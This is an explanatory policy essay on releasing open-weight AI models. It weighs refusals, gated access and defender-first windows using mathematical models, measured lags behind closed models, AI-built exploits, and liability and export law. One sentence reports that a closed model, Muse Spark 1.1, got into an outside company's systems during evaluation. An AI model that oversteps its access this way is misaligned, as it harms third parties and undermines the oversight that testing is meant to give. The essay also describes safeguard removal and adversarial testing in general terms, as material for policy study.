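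Defenders can undo safeguards just as attackers can. A security team whose open-weight model refuses to analyse malicious code can remove the refusals or download a copy without them, but it can't easily restore knowledge the model was never trained on. Safeguards that are harder to remove therefore stop more attackers but also hinder defenders more. Modular training could reduce this problem by letting developers give vetted defenders the complete model, but those defenders would then depend on a provider again, which many of them chose open weights to avoid.

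### Why a removable safeguard can still be worth having

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can reduce misuse even though a skilled person can remove the refusals cheaply, because many people who would misuse a model if it took one sentence won't do so if it takes an afternoon. Many people used Grok to undress others in photographs, although modified open-weight generators that could do the same had been available for years. Some of Grok's users surely didn't know how to run those generators or didn't want to make the effort.

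A removable safeguard is worth having if the harm it deters is greater than the defensive and commercial value lost to the friction it causes. Harm doesn't count as deterred if the misuser does it with another model instead.

Suppose that 900 casual misusers would each do $2,000 of damage with a model that never refuses, and that refusals make 60% of them give up. (All the numbers here are invented.) The refusals then prevent $1.08m of harm. They also cost 10,000 honest users $50 of working time each, and lead 20 security teams to abandon the model, at a loss of $20,000 per team. These costs total $900,000, so the refusals are worth having. They would stop being worth their cost if fewer than 50% of casual misusers gave up, which could happen if copies without refusals became easy to find. At 40%, for example, the refusals would prevent only $720,000 of harm.

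This calculation leaves out skilled attackers because the refusals don't stop them. Adding refusals is equally worthwhile whether those attackers could do $1m of damage or $1bn. Their damage matters a great deal, however, to the decision to publish the model at all. A developer that uses removable refusals as a reason to publish a dangerous model is wrongly counting on the refusals to stop skilled attackers.

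A model's size partly determines how many casual misusers give up. Someone who downloads a modified image generator can run it on a good home computer. A copy of K3.1 Pro without refusals would need hardware costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, or a host willing to offer it. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers. Refusals are therefore more likely to deter casual misuse of very large models, provided that hosts run the official version and that version refuses. K3.1 Pro did not refuse in the British tests, so a casual attacker could rent access to it.

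## Whether withholding a model delays attackers or defenders

Skilled attackers can remove the refusals from a published model, so a developer that wants to keep a dangerous ability from them has to withhold the weights. This works only until the attackers get an equivalent ability some other way. In the meantime, hospitals, small firms and volunteer maintainers can't use the model for defence either. These defenders may wait longer than the attackers, because they are unlikely to steal a model or open an account under a false name.

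Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (July 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, the best policy depends at least as much on factors that have little to do with delay as on how quickly attackers and defenders each find a substitute.

### Four policies and three groups

In this analysis, a developer that has finished a model has four options. It can keep the model gated permanently. It can give selected defenders the model now and publish the weights later, which is called a defender-first window. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards such as refusals or with as few restrictions as possible.

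Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised gangs, look for a substitute while the model is gated, and can remove the safeguards once the weights are public. Casual misusers don't look for a substitute. They act mainly when access is easy, and safeguards deter some of them. Defenders are numerous and dispersed, and they look after different software, so they provide more protection when more of them take part.

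Under gated access, skilled attackers and dispersed defenders each find a good enough substitute at a random time, and each group has its own rate, *λ*. At a rate of 0.95 a year, a group without a substitute has about a 1.8% chance of finding one in a given week and waits an average of 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 years. A group's total rate is the sum of its rates for separate routes. If attackers had hypothetical rates of 0.15 for theft, 0.30 for distillation and 0.50 for a foreign release, their total would be 0.95, and a developer that made theft impossible would lower it only to 0.80.

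The harm that skilled attackers do depends on the gap between their capability and the defenders'. With Commey's starting values and a gated model, the formulas give a harm of 0.46 units a year when neither group has a substitute, 0.49 when both do, 1.24 when only the attackers do, and 0.12 when only the defenders do. The units are arbitrary, but most of the extra harm comes from periods when attackers are ahead. Welfare is the benefit to users minus this harm and the damage from casual misuse, with later years counting for less. Open releases also carry a one-time loss because nobody can recall the weights.

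### How long each group goes without

The discount rate, *ρ*, is 0.35, so access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today. A group that has the model from the first day gets 1/*ρ*, or 2.86, discounted years of access in total. If it has to wait until time *T*, it gets *e*^(−*ρT*)/*ρ*. Averaging over all the possible waits gives its expected access under restriction:

*A* = *λ*/(*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*))

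In the baseline case, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. The attackers' score is 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, and the defenders' is 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. Restriction therefore makes attackers lose 0.77 discounted years of access and defenders lose 0.95.

Attackers score higher than defenders whenever their rate is higher, whatever the discount rate. This result partly follows from Commey's choice of the two rates. Even if defenders lose more access than attackers, that alone doesn't make release the better policy. The scores also exclude casual misusers, who have almost no access under restriction and would get nearly all their access from a release.

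### What a release adds by a given date

A policymaker may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. If a model is worth *q* to a group, releasing it raises the group's expected capability at date *t* by *qe*^(−*λt*), which is *q* times the chance that the group would still have had no substitute by then. In the baseline, *q* is 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders. After a year, the increase is about 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders.

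Under the same formula, release helps attackers more than defenders at dates less than about seven months away. Hardly anyone has found a substitute by then, so the result depends mainly on the baseline assumption that the model is slightly more useful for attack. Two people could accept all of these numbers and still disagree about whom a release helps if they are considering different dates.

Release can also favour attackers by a wide margin. In one of Commey's cases, the model is equally useful to both groups, but attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year (an average wait of five years) and defenders at 1.5 a year (eight months). After a year, release has added 3.7 times as much to attackers' capability as to defenders' (0.82 compared with 0.22). This could happen if rival providers served defenders promptly and were good at turning attackers away.

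Release can help attackers more than defenders even when attackers find substitutes faster. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2.0 and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defense, release adds 0.68 to the attackers and 0.61 to the defenders after a year.

### When release overtakes gating

The faster skilled attackers find substitutes, the less gating achieves. In a simplified version where harm is proportional to capability, there can be a threshold rate above which release is better. Let *θ* be gating's lead over release if attackers never found a substitute, divided by all the discounted harm they would do if they had the model from the start. The threshold is then

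*λ** = *ρθ*/(1 − *θ*)

Suppose attackers with permanent access would do $100m of harm, and gating would be $40m better than release if they never got access. Then *θ* is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.23 a year, so release is better if attackers would take less than about 4.3 years on average to find a substitute. If gating were $80m better instead, release would be better only if they took less than about eight and a half months on average. If *θ* is 1 or more, gating is better however quickly attackers find a substitute, and if *θ* is zero or less, release is better even if they never find one.

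In the full version, harm rises faster than the attackers' lead. Putting the baseline numbers into its formulas gives a threshold substitution rate of about 0.34 a year, so immediate release with safeguards beats permanent gating if attackers need less than about three years to find a substitute. If casual misuse does twice as much harm as the baseline assumes, the threshold rises nearly eightfold to about 2.6 a year, or between four and five months, even though casual misusers don't look for substitutes in this model.

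If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding this one doesn't reduce what the state can do. Gating is then worthwhile only if the casual misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders and other users lose.

### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window provides a real head start only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders deploy at rate *μ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance of this is

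*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *λ* is the attackers' rate. The baseline *μ* is 2.5, which means that an average deployment takes just under five months. A three-month window then succeeds about 42% of the time. Attackers are not the main obstacle here, since only 46% of deployments would finish within three months even if no attacker ever found a substitute. A window of two weeks, which is what Z.ai gave its partners before publishing GLM-5.3, would succeed about 9% of the time. Without any time limit the chance is 72%.

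If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer one hardly helps. The announced length of a window is therefore a poor guide to its value. Most of the open-source flaws in Project Glasswing's public ledger still had no recorded fix after seven months, so a five-month deployment time may be too optimistic for volunteer-maintained software.

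The formula also describes a single deployment. It leaves out fixes that don't work, as well as selected recipients who leak the model.

### The ranking and its assumptions

Commey calculated welfare for each policy at the baseline, choosing the best length for the window. To see how far the ranking depended on the starting values, the study then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread across a range for each, and repeated this with wider ranges. (The window's share in the last column is what remains after the other three.)

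| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Gated access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The window ranks first at the baseline, but only narrowly, and its best length is 1.72 years. That is close to the calculation's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation. A three-month window scores −1.113 by the same formulas, almost the same as immediate release with safeguards. The long window scores better partly because it delays casual misuse and the one-time loss by nearly two years, a benefit unrelated to giving defenders a head start.

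Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of the combinations, but that is not the probability that they are the best policy in reality. Commey chose the baseline and ranges to illustrate how the mechanisms compete, not from measurements, and the shares change a great deal with the ranges. With narrower ranges, gated access is best in only 7.7% of combinations. With wider ones, it is best almost as often as safeguarded open weights.

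Within the main ranges, the speed at which attackers find substitutes affects the best policy less than the amount of casual misuse does, although arguments about delay usually focus on speed. Gated access is the best policy in 25% of the combinations where attackers are slowest to find substitutes and 13% of those where they are fastest. Its share rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of casual misuse to 38% in the highest. The benefits that users get from openness also matter a lot.

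Commey also tried adding a delay between publication and effective use. With the other values at baseline, immediate release with safeguards then beats the window only if defenders get the model working before skilled attackers do. This is hard to achieve with a model as large as Kimi K3, because a state agency can probably arrange the hardware faster than a small hospital can.

The calculation assumes that under gated access, casual misuse stays at 4% of its unrestricted level forever and ordinary users never get the benefits of openness. This assumption seems especially doubtful, because another company may publish a similar model, which would bring both the misuse and the benefits anyway. If that happens after six months, the first developer's decision affects only 0.46 of the 2.86 discounted years, or about a sixth. Gating would then prevent much less casual misuse than the calculation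 assumes, and release would add much less benefit.

### A race between one attacker and one defender

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) argues more firmly for a defender-first window. It models a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab can release its new model to both sides at once, give it to the defender some weeks early, or withhold it from both. The defender and attacker then race over up to three software flaws for 48 one-week rounds.

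The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker can find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a fix the defender has shipped. The probability that an attempt at a step succeeds depends on the attacker's or defender's AI model. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the analysis uses estimates that GPT-5.1 made from benchmark results while playing five kinds of security expert.

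The attacker has fewer steps to complete than the defender, which largely determines who finishes first. By the panel's estimates, if both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker working on a single flaw needs about 7 weeks on average to produce an exploit, and the defender needs about 10 to ship a fix. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks, so on average the fix ships first.

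Giving both sides a better model makes them both faster but leaves the attacker ahead. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses barely change. When the game has two flaws, the lab's best choice for Mythos Preview is to give it to the defender 24 weeks early. Compared with immediate release, this cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth and saves the defender the equivalent of about 3.5 weeks of attacks on an unpatched flaw.

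To test the result, Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated probabilities according to how much the five simulated experts disagreed. For each of four successive pairs of models, releasing early to the defender was best in 80% to 95% of these variations. This test is limited because all five experts were the same language model and could share the same mistake.

The result also owes a lot to the rules of the game. Neither immediate release nor withholding can give the defender a better model than the attacker has, so an early release is the only way to create a lead. The length of the window depends on what each week of delay costs the lab, and the researchers picked a value from the range where the choice was not trivial. The game has no casual misusers, and it doesn't count what ordinary users lose while they wait. (The defender can also see exactly how far the attacker has got, which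 no real defender can, though the researchers argue that this doesn't affect the choice of policy.)

The game's most important assumption about delay is that the attacker keeps the old model until the lab makes the new one public. At Commey's baseline rate, a skilled attacker would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days. A window of that length starting with Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 would have ended on 22 September. By then, the weights of GLM-5.3, which did nearly as well as Mythos Preview in tests by Fasano and colleagues, had been public for about three weeks. The last few weeks of the window would therefore have protected defenders less than the game assumes.

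In both studies, a period of selective access can beat both immediate release and permanent gating. The studies differ on how robust this result is, mainly because they allow attackers to do different things while waiting.

### How far open-weight models lag

If an attacker can neither steal a closed model nor gain access to one, the obvious substitute is the next good open-weight release. Several groups have measured how long such releases take to arrive.

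Britain's AISI gave open and closed models 70 short security tasks and matched open models to closed ones with similar success rates. It also compared how far models got through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Epoch AI also has a broader index of general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a model's weights came out to the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

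| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026: GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026: best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026: Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days at release |
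| *How far behind are open models?*: public benchmarks | General | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*: private benchmarks | General | 8 to 10 months |

The short end of AISI's range comes from the 70 tasks and the long end from the simulated network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. It concluded from its December tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro that the newer, shorter lag had broadly held.

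Estimates of how far a model lags behind the frontier can differ by months depending on who measures it. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, while Barry estimated six to seven. The estimates differ even more between public and private benchmarks. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look closer to the frontier than it is.

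General ability is also a poor guide to a particular dangerous ability. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But it failed all 41 times when CAISI tested whether it could write exploits that hijack a target, the most serious outcome in the test. The most cyber-capable models succeeded in 20 of the 41 on average. An attacker who wanted a substitute that could write such exploits would still have been waiting after K3 came out.

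### Why a release lag is not an attacker's waiting time

Suppose a company gives vetted defenders a new model in April and a rival publishes the weights of an equally good one in September. The release lag is five months, but an attacker's delay can be shorter or longer. A gang that buys a vetted customer's login in May waits one month. A gang that downloads the rival's model in September but doesn't get it working until December waits eight. A gang that only wants to write convincing scam emails doesn't have to wait, because an older open-weight model is already good enough for that.

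These measurements of the lag mostly count from a closed model's public release, but Raschka points out that the company may have had the model for months before that. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long a rival would take to match it from the day of the decision. Withholding the model might also make the lag longer than past releases suggest, because rivals can distil a model more easily when anyone can query it than when only a few hundred organisations can.

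A release lag is a single number for everybody, which is the biggest problem with using it to judge whether attackers or defenders are delayed more. Commey's result about access depends on the difference between the rates at which the two groups obtain a substitute. When a rival publishes its weights, both groups can download them on the same day. If nearly everyone got their substitute this way, the two rates would be about equal and restriction would give attackers no relative advantage. They would gain one only through routes that defenders can't or won't use, such as theft. Commey's calculation treats the two groups' waiting times as independent, so it doesn't allow for one event that ends the wait for both.

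As a rough illustration, an average wait of five months corresponds to a rate of 2.4 a year, much higher than either baseline rate. If both groups had that rate, an immediate release would add only about 9% of the model's direct value to either group's expected capability after a year. An immediate release could still matter a great deal in the first few months, especially if attackers needed the model only once.

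Measuring the real rates would require tracking particular kinds of users. Researchers could ask hospitals and software maintainers when they first had a model that could do a given job, whether their provider allowed them to use it for that job, and when the resulting protection was in place. Attackers are much harder to track, though police seizures, stolen-account markets and criminal forums would provide some evidence. Nobody has published such figures for either group.

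### Patches and vaccines

Delay helps only if someone uses the time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restrictions become harder to maintain as training gets cheaper, so society also has to reduce the damage that a widely available capability can do. Society can make misuse harder, stop it from succeeding, or limit the losses afterwards. Against scam emails, for example, a company could hide its employees' contact details, train employees to spot fakes, and restrict what each employee can access.

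In software, defenders have a large advantage in principle, since one good fix can protect every user. But attackers can also use the fix to find the flaw. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of them. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Each of these attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

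An open-weight model can now do some of this too. In the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each release, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Firefox now ships updates every week, so an attacker could be ready days before the fix reaches users. But on the most recent versions, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The researchers spent more than $100,000 setting up and developing the Firefox attack, and a similar amount on Chrome without success. They do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

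The balance therefore depends heavily on how quickly people install fixes. If developers keep a fix private until it is ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend, attackers lose most of their warning. But this does little for an organisation that takes months to update its machines. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stopped the attack on his company could stop millions more. Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, because Hugging Face has engineers who can run a large model during an emergency and most hospitals don't.

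Biology may be different because defence could take years, as Dario Amodei argued in his July statement. A model might help researchers design a vaccine quickly, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. The first COVID vaccines reached the public in under a year, but vaccinating most of the world took much longer. There is also no single update that protects everyone against a whole class of viruses, whereas a software company can repair a flaw for all its customers.

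In Commey's formula for a defender-first window, the chance that a defence is ready in time depends heavily on how quickly attackers find substitutes. Suppose a biological defence takes five years on average and skilled attackers still find substitutes at the baseline rate of 0.95 a year. The defence then has only a 4% chance of being ready within a three-month window and before attackers find a substitute. With an unlimited window, the chance is 17%, or 80% if attackers need 20 years on average.

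These inputs are as uncertain as the rest, and making a biological weapon takes more than a model. But the inputs suggest that a few months of early access would do little for biological defence, though it might be enough time to repair a web browser. Withholding such a model would help mainly by keeping attackers from any substitute for many years, and one company can't do that alone if a rival publishes the same capability six months later.

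## How law can change the balance: liability, testing and restrictions

Unlike a single company, a government can set rules for all developers, but only within its jurisdiction. It can make developers pay for harm, require tests before release, or forbid some releases and uses. Each measure also affects which businesses can enter the market.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, compared American, European and Chinese rules as of 1 July 2026. With later developments added, the rules that matter most for open weights are:

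| Rule | Latest status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applies to new models since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Documentation for most models, risk testing for the largest |
| EU Product Liability Directive | National laws due by 9 December 2026 | Developers answer for defective AI products without proof of fault |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety disclosures and incident reports |
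| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in 2027 | Similar to California's |
| US pre-release review | Voluntary, under an order of 2 June 2026 | A 30-day government check of hacking ability |
| China's AI export list | Draft of 16 October 2026 | Export licences, with an exemption for published technology |

### Making the developer pay

A developer that has to compensate everyone its model harms will count that harm when it decides whether to publish. In the earlier invented example, a developer with a cloud business earned $8.4m by opening its model and $8m by gating it. Open release led to 20 harmful users and gating to two. Without liability, the developer opened the model however much damage the harmful users did.

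If the developer is fully liable and each harmful user does *h* dollars of damage, opening earns the developer $8.4m − 20*h* and gating earns it $8m − 2*h*, so it opens only if *h* is below about $22,000. But society gains from opening as long as *h* is below about $1.31m. Between those two figures, liability makes the developer gate a model that would do more good than harm if opened.

This happens because the developer pays for all of the harm but gets little of the benefit. Before counting harm, opening the model adds $23.5m to welfare but only $400,000 to the developer's profit. The developer would make the right choice if it had to pay just 1.7% of the harm, or if it paid for all of it and the government gave it $23.1m for opening, though nobody could calculate such figures for a real model.

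Liability can also make a developer pay for harm that would have happened anyway. If half of the 18 extra harmful users could do the same damage with another model, society's threshold rises to $2.61m. The developer's threshold stays at $22,000 unless courts reduce the damages because a substitute existed.

All this assumes that victims can trace the harm to the model. Suppose they can trace it for every misuser of a hosted model, because the provider keeps records, but for only one in twenty misusers of downloaded copies. The developer then expects to pay for the harm done by two misusers if it gates the model, and by one if it releases the weights. Liability now gives it a reason to release them, even if each misuser does $10m of damage. In this example, liability favours release whenever victims can trace less than a tenth of the harm done with downloaded copies.

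A developer also can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $10bn takes a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1bn, but the company's expected loss is only $10m. A foreign developer may have few assets that a local court can seize, so an American who wins a case against Z.ai might collect nothing. American developers can't avoid the courts so easily, and they publish less.

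### Liability for modifiers and hosting sites

Lawmakers could instead put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that this may be the firms that provide access to models, since they can see how customers use them. A repository can easily delete an image model labelled with a private woman's name, but it can't tell whether a security team or an extortionist will download a copy of GLM-5.3 that has had its refusals removed. If the repository is liable for both models, it will probably delete the GLM-5.3 copy too, and security teams will lose a useful tool.

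The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers. Gomes (2026) adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that businesses which deploy modified models can also be liable under it. These rules seem well suited to a patient harmed because a clinic's software recorded the wrong dose, but less well suited to the victim of a cyberattack, because the attacker's tool was not defective. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025. The United States has no federal statute on AI liability, so the law is developing through court cases, including Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI over an allegedly defective product.

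Developers find it hard to predict their liability for what strangers do with their models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that legislators and courts disagree about what counts as reasonable care, and that closed developers can comply more easily because they control how people use their models. One remedy would be to reduce the liability of developers that pass a specified test before release, though this would require a good test.

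### What a test would have to measure

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to test them, submit them to independent evaluators and publish the findings. Dario Amodei added in a July statement for Anthropic that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would have to take part. AI Frontiers, which wants open models at the frontier, also accepts that the law could require outside evaluation and a documented release decision.

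Attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards after it has been tested, so a common objection is that testing it is pointless. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it or distilling it into another model. That is a reason to require safeguards for both kinds of model, but it doesn't answer the objection to a test that measures only how often the official version refuses harmful requests.

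Evaluators should test the model as a capable attacker would use it, by removing the refusals, fine-tuning it on dangerous tasks and giving it tools, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss. They should then compare the result with the models and tools people already have, or they will attribute existing risks to the new model. They also need to leave a margin for better fine-tuning methods, because the developer can't withdraw the weights when somebody invents one.

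According to MacCarthy, the American review apparently excluded open-weight models as of August. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model, got into an outside company's systems while independent testers were evaluating it. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. A review limited to closed models would cover version 1.1 but not version 1.2, even though Meta could not recall the weights of 1.2 once it had published them.

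MacCarthy also argues that a review needs the power to ban models that fail. A developer whose open-weight model failed could still recover some of its investment by offering the model through a hosted interface, or by filtering the training data and trying again. However, the Kimi K3.1 Pro results suggest that filtering late in training removes only part of a model's hacking ability.

### Delay and thresholds

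David Sacks, the White House adviser, called a testing agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts that it would cause long waits and handicap the US against China. Delay could be expensive, because the typical frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves in about twelve weeks as better models arrive. If a model loses value at the same rate while it waits for approval, it would lose about 22% of its share during a 30-day review. The loss would be much smaller if its rivals had to wait too.

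Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China already reviews its models. Services offered to the public there must pass a security assessment, and more than 700 large models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. This shows that a fast-moving industry can operate with review before launch. But the rules concern public-facing services and give a lot of attention to political content, so they don't show that Moonshot would wait for a hacking test before publishing weights.

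Most proposals exempt small developers by setting a threshold. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports that Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and only if the developer has over $500m in AI revenue or over $1bn in research spending.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold. A start-up that fine-tunes a small model for clinics would be far below it.

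But neither measure tracks danger very closely. The image generators that people use to make nude pictures of strangers run on home computers and take far fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, so a compute threshold would miss the best-documented harm. A revenue threshold can also miss a company that earns little from its best model because it gives the model away.

AI Frontiers objects that thresholds create a "regulatory cliff" near the frontier, beyond which only closed developers can comfortably operate. Open models would then always stay behind, and everyone who needed the best models would have to rent them from a few companies. This would certainly happen if the limit were set relative to the best closed model. For example, a rule requiring open models to stay six months behind would keep them behind forever, however harmless the best models became.

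A fixed threshold is different, because models below it keep improving as training methods do. Above it, open models fall behind only if they can't pass the test, or if the test costs more than the developer of a free model can afford. Regulators could reduce the problem further by basing the test on what defenders can currently withstand, so that a model that failed this year might pass next year, once defences had improved.

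AI Frontiers also calls for strong evidence of danger before any restriction, and wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. GLM-5.3's results have made that claim much harder to defend for hacking, but the evidence on biological weapons is still thin.

### Exemptions and disclosure

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from documenting the model for regulators or for businesses that build on it, but they must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and Qiu and colleagues note that developers lose it if they charge for the model. Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify, since its licence requires large hosts to negotiate.

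The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess risks, test the model by attacking it and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The exemption therefore reduces paperwork for smaller developers but offers little to a company deciding whether to publish a frontier model's weights.

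Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned as soon as that month to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell mostly closed models.

Gomes points out a gap in the Act's treatment of modified models. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computation used to train the original. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models, they used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. The high threshold lets a clinic fine-tune a model without hiring lawyers, but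 it also exempts nearly everyone who removes a model's refusals. A lower threshold would burden many clinics before it caught an anonymous extortionist.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Companies with more than $500m in revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties with a 72-hour deadline. Neither law stops a company from publishing weights. Incident reporting is also much less useful for a downloaded model, because the developer may not learn of an incident until it is in the news.

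Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes rewarding openness instead. American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. To get it, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Developers could refuse the deal, so it is less likely than a compulsory rule to create the openness trap, in which a company forced to open its model raises its fees. Regular releases would also help application developers plan. But letting the largest AI companies cooperate more closely could weaken competition among them, so the protection would have to be narrow.

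### Proposals against Chinese models

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not imposed the ban on Chinese open-weight models that officials discussed in July, but was using narrower measures such as bans on government purchases. In September, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) described a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

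In November, the Treasury and the White House discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report cited in ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). This would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

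On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models. The report compares the models with Huawei's network equipment, which spread through American networks until Congress funded a $5bn programme to replace it. A model is harder to trace than network equipment because anyone can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The committees' recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models businesses are using.

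A ban on business use of open-weight models would greatly reduce entry but do little to stop attackers. In the invented example, suppose that application developers must use the gated model but the open one stays online. The number of developers falls from 700 to 400, society loses $23.5m, and all 20 harmful users carry on. The example illustrates Amodei's objection. The head of the Little Tech Association, which has an interest in the matter because it represents nearly 200 companies, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" in ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

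The House report describes an attack that illustrates the point. In late September and early October, several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered break-ins. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule about which models American companies may use would not have protected the banks. (The case doesn't show how much the open release added, since the attacker might have managed with another model.)

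MacCarthy instead defends a ban on distributing models that fail a safety test. Most people get weights from repositories such as Hugging Face or use them through American cloud companies, and US law can reach both. He concedes that it can't easily reach foreign hosts, so he wants cooperation with China.

Such a ban would work best against casual misuse of very large models, because it would remove the most convenient hosts. It would do little to stop misuse of small image generators, which people can share and run at home, or misuse by a state agency with its own chips.

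Stout and the critics cited in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) object that rules against open models would protect the largest companies. That is a reason to let someone independent run the tests, but some models may still be unsafe to distribute.

### Where export controls can work

Export controls give governments little power over weights that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that these controls work only at the right points in the chain. Stout explains that adding Moonshot to the Entity List, an American export blacklist, would restrict what US firms can supply to it but would not stop anybody from downloading its models. Published software is mostly outside the export rules. The main emergency-powers law also exempts informational materials, and courts used that exemption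 to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

In January 2025 the US government wrote a rule that controlled the export of some model weights but exempted published ones. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post with nearly the same title as Gomes's paper, quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the benefits of publishing open weights "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

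A government could require a licence before a domestic company publishes a model. But according to an article in Just Security, developers would then have to check who their users are, which would end open access, and export controls do little about misuse at home. Hosted models are easier to control, as shown by the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first time the United States applied export controls to a model rather than to chips. So export controls currently have the greatest effect on gated access, where providers can already monitor and exclude users.

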